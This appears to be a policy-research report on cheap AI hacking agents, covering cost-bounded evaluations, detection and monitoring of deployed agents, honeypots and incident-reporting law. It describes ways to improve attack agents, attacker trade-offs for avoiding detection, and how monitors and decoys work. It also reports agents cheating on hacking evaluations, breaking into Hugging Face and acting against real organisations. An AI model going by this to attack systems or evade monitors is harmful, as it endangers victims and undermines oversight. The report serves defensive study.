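In the best-known test of this kind, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a group led by Princeton University researchers gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside advice. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same open-weight model that the LameHug malware used. The agent solved 58 per cent of 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students, with a single attempt of up to 20 steps at each.

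Wei and colleagues tried five ways to improve the agent. The first two simply allowed more attempts at each puzzle and more steps in each attempt. In the third, the model read the record of its last failure and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. In the fourth, the researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs on practice puzzles. In the fifth, the model designed new versions of its harness and kept the ones that scored best on practice puzzles.

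Within the budget, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, to above 81 per cent. Rewriting the instructions worked better than trying again. Training on the 33 runs also helped on new puzzles, but repeating the training too many times made the model's solutions less varied, and extra attempts helped less.

This budget is tiny by the standards of AI law. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI work, so eight hours at full speed would come to

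8 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Programs rarely use more than a third to a half of a chip's full speed, so the real figure is probably about 10¹⁹. That is a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies this model becomes responsible for it as a developer only after using about 150,000 times as much compute.

The 40 per cent gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting score counts one attempt and the improved score counts several. The retry formula would give 82 per cent after two attempts (1 − 0.42²), although simply repeating attempts raised the score by less than the formula predicts because the puzzles differ in difficulty. The result is still useful because a real attacker can also try again, so an evaluator who reports one attempt understates the danger.

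However, an agent cannot always try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an agent can reset, such as a copy of a program on its own computer, from those where failed attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account. They allowed the agent only one attempt in the second kind. The attacker must then improve the agent beforehand, through training or a better harness, and these methods needed more computation for a smaller gain.

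### How much do more tokens help?

Most of an agent's budget usually goes on tokens. *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated time horizons for frontier models on hacking tasks at several token limits. Its horizons are like METR's, but for a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon also grew about 60 per cent faster from one model to the next at the higher limit.

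Long tasks account for much of this effect, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes a person an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

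Runs with the higher limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the testing company Irregular in March 2026. Many criminals could afford that, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens does not show what they could do with an agent.

Extra tokens help much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate on a set of difficult mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points. In a test of medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack.

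Feedback has a similar effect. When models could submit repeated answers to questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, their scores rose by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Hackers usually get such feedback without extra effort.

How an agent divides its tokens also matters. On the same exam, splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent, but on the mathematics problems it added less than 3 points. Evaluators who try only one long run, or only many short ones, may therefore miss the best use of a budget.

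These results come from frontier models, and a small model might not match them however many tokens it had. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from large budgets, while some older ones soon stopped improving. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports curves of the same general shape for four sizes of one open model family. All the agents in that study kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance levelled off in long runs of ten leading models, and that agents that made several attempts often failed to pick the correct one.

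AISI's hardest test illustrates how much the choice of model still affects both success and cost. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held research. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, but at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

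The $168 figure is a poor estimate of what it would cost to break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defender responded to the attack, and a set-up error let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to break through to. However, AISI thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with comparable hacking ability during 2027. At first, such models will probably be too big for a single GPU.

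### Cost per success

Evaluators can compare agents with different prices and success rates by the average cost of a success, which also decides whether an agent can pay for itself. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for a model m and a problem p as

v(m, p) = C / R

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average, each costing C. The lowest value of v among all available models is the current price of solving the problem. If no model can ever solve it, the price is infinite.

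Suppose agent A costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, while agent B costs $100 an attempt and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. On average, a success costs $40 with A ($2 / 0.05) and $125 with B ($100 / 0.80). An attacker who can fail without consequences should choose A, despite its lower success rate.

As with retries, an average can hide tasks that the agent never solves. If all of A's successes come from half of its tasks, a success on that half costs $20, and A can't solve the other half at any budget. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost for each task before averaging.

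The cost of a success also depends on how much the attacker spends on a run before giving up. If the limit on each run is very low, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers the cost until most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong, and then the cost rises again. AISI and Irregular found this U-shaped curve in their data, and an attacker would want to set the limit near its lowest point.

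*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured costs on 39 professional hacking puzzles. It ran each model three times per puzzle in a simple ReAct harness and stopped any run that exceeded a dollar limit. The table gives the cost per solved puzzle, as calculated in the paper.

| Model | Limit per run | Puzzles solved | Refusals (of 117 runs) | Cost per solved puzzle | Average tool calls |
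|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | 21 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | 145 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | 1 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash is a low-priced open-weight model, but with the $2.10 limit it cost more per solved puzzle than GPT-5.5 because it needed about seven times as many tool calls. With the lower limit it cost less per solved puzzle than GPT-5.5, though it solved fewer puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low mostly because of its safeguards. It solved 87.2 per cent of the puzzles after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. An anonymous attacker would face those safeguards, and so might do better with the DeepSeek model than with a stronger model that refuses to help.

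In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported larger price differences. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also behind the frontier. But on shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

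XBOW, a company that uses AI agents to test its customers' security, publishes similar comparisons. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers the strongest models in several price categories. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that Grok 4.5 found and exploited about 75 per cent of known flaws for $1 and close to 90 per cent for a few dollars. GLM-5.2 did better than Grok 4.5 when the budget was only a few cents, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the largest budgets. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models can now overtake frontier ones if they have more time. Six months earlier, he says, an open model would have got lost in a long task.

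XBOW gains business if people believe that attacks are becoming cheap, so its figures need independent confirmation. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* says that the test applications contain flaws the company had already found. The success rates are therefore probably too high, because the test leaves out any flaw that XBOW's agents had always missed. However, AISI, which has no product to sell, found the same trend towards cheaper attacks.

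These price comparisons aren't direct evidence about low-compute agents. GLM-5.2 is far too large for one GPU, and its price is low partly because many customers share the servers that run it. To learn what agents can achieve on a single GPU, evaluators would have to draw a separate curve for models that fit on one.

### What if someone notices the failures?

Cost per success assumes that a failed attempt costs only the computation it used. On a live network, a failure may also set off an alarm. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and let d be the probability that the defender detects a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. Each attempt ends the attack with success (probability p) or with detection (probability (1 − p)d), and otherwise the attacker tries again. The probability that success comes first is therefore

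p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With d = 0.05, this gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.51 for agent A and 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.99 for agent B. B is therefore the better choice for a spy who needs to enter one particular company, even though each success with A costs less than a third as much.

An attacker who can move on to another victim may still prefer A. Detection does not change A's average spending on computation, which remains $40 per success if there is always another equally easy target. But defenders catch A about 0.95 times for every success, and B about once in 80 successes. If each detection costs the attacker L dollars in lost accounts and servers, the full cost of a success is

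A: $40 + 0.95 × L
B: $125 + 0.0125 × L

The two are equal when L is about $91. Below that, the cheap agent is the better buy. Defenders can therefore make cheap agents unattractive without detecting every attempt, if each detection does enough damage to the attacker's operation, for instance by exposing a server used against many other victims.

The example gives both agents the same d, but a weak agent may also be more likely to raise an alarm on each attempt. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per puzzle and GPT-5.5 averaged 21. If each call touched a live system and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm per attempt would be 13.5 per cent for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. This is only an illustration, since many of those calls ran on the agent's own machine, where a victim could not have seen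 them.

Evaluators have little data on d. AISI's simulated networks impose no penalty for triggering alerts, and Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scored evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, so models can evidently get better at breaking in without getting much better at hiding. A cost-bounded test would be much more informative if the network had a working monitoring system and evaluators reported the number of alerts before each success as well as the money spent.

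### Objections

A dollar budget is a poor limit for an attacker who steals computing power, as the worm was designed to do. But stolen machines still take time to process tokens, so evaluators can report tokens, GPU-hours and days alongside dollars. These measures also stay the same when a provider changes its prices. XBOW attributes Grok 4.5's advantage mainly to its price, since it used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to reach the same results. Doubling that price would make Grok a worse purchase, but it wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

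A more serious difficulty is that nobody can try every harness. Ten models and twenty harnesses already make 200 combinations, even before varying the instructions. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness and describe their results as a conservative lower limit. A cost-bounded test can therefore show that $100 is enough for a certain attack, but not that it is too little. Wei and colleagues suggest raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. That makes a reassuring result more credible, although a better harness could still overturn it.

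Results also go out of date quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex mathematical problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. If the cost of an attack halved every four months, one that cost $10,000 would cost $1,250 a year later. Tests can also become too easy sooner than expected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Evaluators would need to repeat their tests every few months and keep harder ones in reserve. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, which would make frequent testing more affordable.

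Publishing the results could help attackers, since a list of agents ranked by cost per success would show them which to use. Researchers have differed on how much to disclose. Wei and colleagues released their code, Kassianik and colleagues published scores but no working attacks, and Guan and colleagues declined to name the worm's model. One compromise is to publish the curve for each class of hardware and share the winning harness only with people who can repair the weaknesses it exploited, but then outsiders could not check the result.

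Nobody has a duty to run such tests on components that other people made. One company may release a model, a volunteer may write a harness and a third person may publish a collection of attack programs, and these may become dangerous only when someone combines them. In *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Wei notes that American negligence law considers whether a harm was foreseeable. A published test showing that a $36 modification makes a model much better at hacking would make it harder for the developer to claim that it could not have foreseen that modification. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original. Neither negligence law nor the bill would make anyone test a new harness for a model that is already two years old.

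### Who could run the tests?

A public body is the most natural choice for testing that no developer is required to do. AISI already tests open-weight models and measures frontier models at several budgets, and it has assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The computation is affordable. With 70 tasks, five attempts at each and an average of $10 per run, testing one combination of model and harness costs $3,500, and testing 50 costs $175,000. Skilled staff and realistic test networks would probably cost much more.

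Universities can do part of the work, as Wei and colleagues did with a single model and public puzzles. Companies such as Irregular and XBOW have the skills and the test systems, but a regulator would want access to their raw results, because their customers and business interests may influence what they publish. A public body could also pay outsiders for better harnesses. AISI offered a bounty for harnesses and new tests in November 2024.

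Whoever tests the agents must be able to contain them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened its security. AISI has also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read the agents' records before they count a success. An open competition would uncover more harnesses than a government laboratory could, but strangers would then be creating the agents that testers want to warn about and running them on their own computers.

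## Could monitoring of deployed agents see what tests before release miss?

Nobody can test every combination of model, harness and target in advance. But a harmful agent has to act on a target, and the people who run its model, its computer or that target may notice. If they can see enough of the agent's activity, they could catch a combination that no evaluator thought to test.

### Who can observe an agent?

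Suppose an agent breaks into online shops, steals card details and uses them to rent more computers. Six groups of people could each notice part of this.

| Who can watch | What they can see | What escapes them | Small open-weight model on a private or stolen computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, replies and requested actions | Downloaded models and other companies' models | Sees nothing |
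| Cloud or hardware host | Accounts, traffic, processor use | The agent's purpose; computers elsewhere | Sees something only if the stolen computer is in its data centre |
| Agent platform | The full log of actions and results | Harnesses that people run themselves | Sees nothing |
| Network operator | Addresses, timing and volume of traffic | Encrypted contents, and which program sent them | Sees traffic to victims, often none to a model |
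| Owner of the target | Logins, commands, changed files | The model, its instructions and other targets | Still sees the attack |
| Payment and identity services | Accounts, documents, payments | Agents that need neither | Still see whatever the agent uses |

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a model running on the agent's own machine creates no outside traffic. If that machine is a hijacked computer, its owner may notice a busy graphics processor or a new file of many gigabytes. A worm like Guan and colleagues' would be easier to notice, because most of its copies query the model over the network.

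Stolen accounts can mislead even a host that monitors for misuse. In spring 2026, an intruder took over a company's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents that collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of Google's findings, reports that the traffic came from the hijacked company's own legitimate addresses.

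### What providers find in their records

A model provider has the fullest view of an attacker's activity while the attacker is using its service. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that label requests and replies as harmful or harmless. It also uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures provide little evidence about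 misuse that Anthropic overlooked.

The clearest warning sign they found of a high-risk account was using the model to move between machines inside a victim's network, which only 54 accounts did. A filter that judges one request at a time could easily miss this, because administrators also log in to one machine after another in their normal work. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. An espionage campaign with the maximum risk score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

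Providers can lose track of an attacker who uses someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks. Providers also see what users write but not what happens afterwards. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI could not confirm everything in those reports, and that the operators had tried to take credit for events they had nothing to do with.

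### Activity logs and early warnings

A company that runs agents for its customers can log every action and result. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that software agents, unlike human ones, can produce such records automatically. But software agents act too fast and too often for people to read every record, so a second program has to do most of the reading.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on past logs to predict whether an unfinished run will fail. After each step, the monitor condenses the agent's action and its result into a short record, updates a running summary of the run and estimates the probability of failure. It raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10 per cent of successful runs would cause a false alarm. On four sets of tasks, including web browsing and customer service, the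 monitor then caught between 56.1 and 93.0 per cent of failing runs on average, and usually gave more warning than rival methods.

PrefixGuard is trained to predict when an agent will fail at its task, so it might not flag one that successfully breaks into a network. Huang and colleagues also checked customer-service runs against five explicit rules and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that had completed their task. Such rules can reveal misconduct even when the agent completes its task. However, both methods need the agent's log, which someone running a hostile agent at home will not share.

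### Decoys

The owner of a possible target can set up decoys, also called honeypots. These are machines, files or passwords with no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses or uses one is suspect.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used decoy servers at ten internet addresses to count AI agents among ordinary attackers. They planted instructions in the servers' responses, such as a request for a command containing the name of the first US president. A fixed script would not follow the request. A person could, but would usually need several seconds, while the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

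In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or roughly one in a million. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents. Three of the 14 had also answered quickly enough to count as confirmed. These counts are probably too low, because any agent that ignored the planted instructions looked like a script, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. The count may have stayed low because AI attackers were rare throughout 2025 or because they became harder to trick.

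Decoys that offer something an attacker wants do not depend on that trick. Horizon3, a security company, compared 21 AI models with 47 human security testers. Its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the study covered 10,962 decisions by the models. The models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time and the people 37 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Another company, Tracebit, planted decoy credentials in an imitation company network and ran agents built on five leading models in it. The decoys raised an alert in every case, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit sells decoys, though, and did not test models stripped of their safeguards, which an attacker with an open-weight model might well use. Attackers can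 also learn to recognise monitoring, so detection rates may fall once a method is well known.

The most revealing decoys imitate unprotected AI servers. An agent that borrows a model, like the tool Sysdig's researchers watched, reveals its instructions to whoever owns the server. In 2026, Symantec's researchers captured the full instructions of an agent with about 74 tools this way, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports. Amazon's decoys recorded a month-long campaign in which agents stole access keys to pay for the model they were using to find more keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the captured records listed hundreds of targets, though the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them. An attacker who runs a small model on their own graphics card does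 not have to send the agent's instructions to someone else's server.

### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Behaviour can also reveal an agent. Amazon's network of decoys, MadPot, records about two billion interactions a day. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes one visitor that carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. The visitor found a decoy server offering unfamiliar tools and used one correctly 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. About a quarter of its actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and its longest pauses, 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

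Amazon has only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports Amazon's reasoning that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and a fixed script could not have used them at all. The argument about scripts is weaker if whoever wrote the script had seen similar tools before. In September, Google had said that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

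Legitimate software can behave in much the same way. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but contact an ordinary online service instead of a language model. On a test computer with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service a program contacts and what software is installed. It flagged no twins, and in most runs it found every agent, but each scan had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that worked intermittently. If the model runs locally, the detector can't use its best clue, the identity of the remote service.

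Someone who sees only the targeted machine may be able to work out which model is attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require some writing, such as a note explaining a change, before they release a password. They compared the wording with samples from 15 known models, also used the names that agents gave for themselves, and identified the right model 90 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, they told four harnesses apart with 92 per cent accuracy, partly by delaying replies to see when each harness gave up. This could help investigators link attacks by the same agent. But the method matches writing to the closest of the known models, so it would misidentify a model that isn't among them.

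What an attacker does often matters more than whether it contains a language model. Network sensors also detect agents that run on heuristics instead of a language model. In July 2026, for example, they detected NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that searches for exposed AI services. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that the number of addresses spreading it rose from almost none to about 139 a day within a week.

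### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Malicious sessions are rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company handles a million agent sessions a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones:

True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

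Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If staff spend ten minutes on each alarm, finding ten attacks takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

PrefixGuard's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day here. That rate suits the monitor's actual purpose, which is to catch failed runs, because failures are common. If 300 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor catches three quarters of them, staff receive 225 true alarms and 70 false ones.

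Combining signals helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose the company investigates only when a second detector also flags the session. If this detector flags 90 per cent of malicious sessions and 1 per cent of honest ones, about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. In practice the gain would be smaller, since an administrator's script that resembles an attack may well trigger both detectors.

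The company can also watch resources that few honest sessions touch. If 78.5 per cent of malicious agents touch a decoy password, as in Horizon3's study, and one honest session in a million touches it by accident, the company gets about 8 true alarms and 1 false one a day. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes thieves who took 53 decoy cloud credentials in six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft.

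Payments are another such resource. The bot-detection company HUMAN Security found that 2.3 per cent of agent activity took place on checkout pages. If the same share of sessions reached a payment, watching only those sessions would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 23, but would miss every attacker that never pays for anything. Payments may not stay rare for long, however. In data from the security company Cequence, the share of visits in which established AI agents signed in, booked, bought or managed an account rose from 1.4 per cent in May 2026 to 13 per cent in November.

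### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes giving agents identifiers so that the people and services they deal with know that an agent is involved and which one it is. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that an identifier should show which developer is accountable.

A bot's name alone does not reliably identify it. The thieves who took the 53 credentials posed as GrokBot, an AI company's web crawler. Cequence's data, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, show that 63 per cent of visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents were searches for passwords and other secrets. Cequence stresses that this does not implicate Perplexity, since any bot can claim the name.

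A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes one such system, Signed Agents, from the internet company Cloudflare.

Signatures can help even if honest agents sign and hostile ones do not, because they shrink the group that needs close attention. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that attackers already use self-hosted models that do not identify themselves as AI. If 90 per cent of the honest sessions in the example carry valid signatures and the company sets them aside, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 100, while the ten malicious sessions would still be monitored. The company could not ignore signed agents completely, because an attacker might hijack one or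 steal its key. About 100,000 honest sessions a day would also attract extra suspicion only because their operators had not signed up.

### Privacy and cost

Under provider monitoring, software and sometimes staff examine conversations that may contain medical questions or business secrets. Canale and Soulis's detector is less intrusive. It records which programs run and which services they contact but never reads the content, and it notifies users when it finds an agent. It therefore could not distinguish an employee's harmless agent from one stealing files.

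Monitoring private computers would be far harder to justify. Finding a small model on a criminal's machine before it acts would require inspecting the machines of many innocent people, some of whom run models at home to keep their data private. Compulsory identifiers raise a different concern, because whoever issues them could decide which agents may use much of the internet. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore treats the concentration of power as a drawback to weigh alongside the loss of privacy.

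Monitoring would also burden small developers. At the rates in the example, a platform with 10,000 sessions a day would investigate about ten false alarms daily to find one attack every ten days. That is more than an hour and a half of work a day, not counting storing logs or deciding what to do after a real alarm. A volunteer who publishes a harness has no logs to examine, because other people run it on their own computers. Monitoring duties therefore fit large hosted services best. For small models on private machines, it is better to invest in defenses at the targets. A hospital, for example, can plant a decoy password for very little money, without knowing what kind of agent will try it.

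## Which behaviours should trigger closer oversight?

Noticing a harmful agent does little good unless someone then stops it or warns its next victim. An incident trigger is a rule, written in advance, that sets out who must act and when.

### The five parts of a trigger

Suppose a company runs agents for its customers. If an agent starts more than three copies of itself without permission, the company's software pauses all the copies and emails the customer, who can restart them after confirming that the task needs them. This rule specifies a behaviour, the level at which it counts, who must act, what they must do, and how the measure ends.

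A trigger that lacks any of these parts tends to fail in an emergency. Staff have to decide on the spot whether the behaviour is serious if no level has been set, and they may restart the agent too early if there is no condition for ending the measure. Both problems arose before the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI let its test continue after an early alarm and then resumed it two days after discovering a break-in.

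A compute threshold applies before anyone uses the model and does not consider what an agent does. Two agents built on the same model fall under the same rule, even if one sorts invoices and the other steals passwords. A behavioural trigger would treat those two differently, but it would treat all password-stealing software the same way, whether it uses a very large model or none. It therefore suits low-compute agents, provided someone can see the behaviour and has the power to respond.

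### What the law already requires

Most incident triggers in existing AI laws require serious harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines critical safety incidents to include harm on the law's catastrophic scale, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. The only incident it defines by conduct alone is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

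The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review the report, but the law specifies no further response to the incident. From 2027, the office must also publish yearly summaries with the names removed, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section.

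New York uses the same four kinds of incident but allows less time to report them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours once they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline, and both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

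The European Union has two sets of duties. The first covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category based on use that includes software for hiring and some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which shows the AI Act as amended in July 2026, providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread breach of the law. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

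However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the postponed rules.

The second set of duties already applies to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI sets the deadlines: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, so a model's behaviour can itself trigger a report. Under the Code, developers then send updates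 at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of taking measures to repair the harm and reduce the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary, although the Act's duty to report is mandatory.

### An agent assembled by a stranger

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, writes a harness for it and runs the agent on a home computer. The agent breaks into a hospital's network and encrypts its records.

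| Rule | Who must report | Time allowed | Does it cover this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| New York's and Illinois's laws, from January 2027 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | No |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, postponed | Provider of the system | 2 to 15 days | Almost certainly not |
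| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Developer of the model | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Not unless the Commission has designated the model |
| US cyber-incident rule, awaiting approval | Organisation attacked | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Yes, if the rule covers the hospital |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Organisation attacked | 24-hour warning, 72-hour report | Yes, for most larger hospitals |

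None of the AI laws would require anyone to report this attack. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the definitions cover only frontier models, and the state offices may choose whether to review these reports.

A larger open-weight model would bring its developer under the state laws, but the developer would first have to learn of the attack. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote in a memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. The bill to rewrite the act, as introduced in January 2026, has no such clause. All three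 states exclude harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", so a developer might argue that the third party's harness was responsible.

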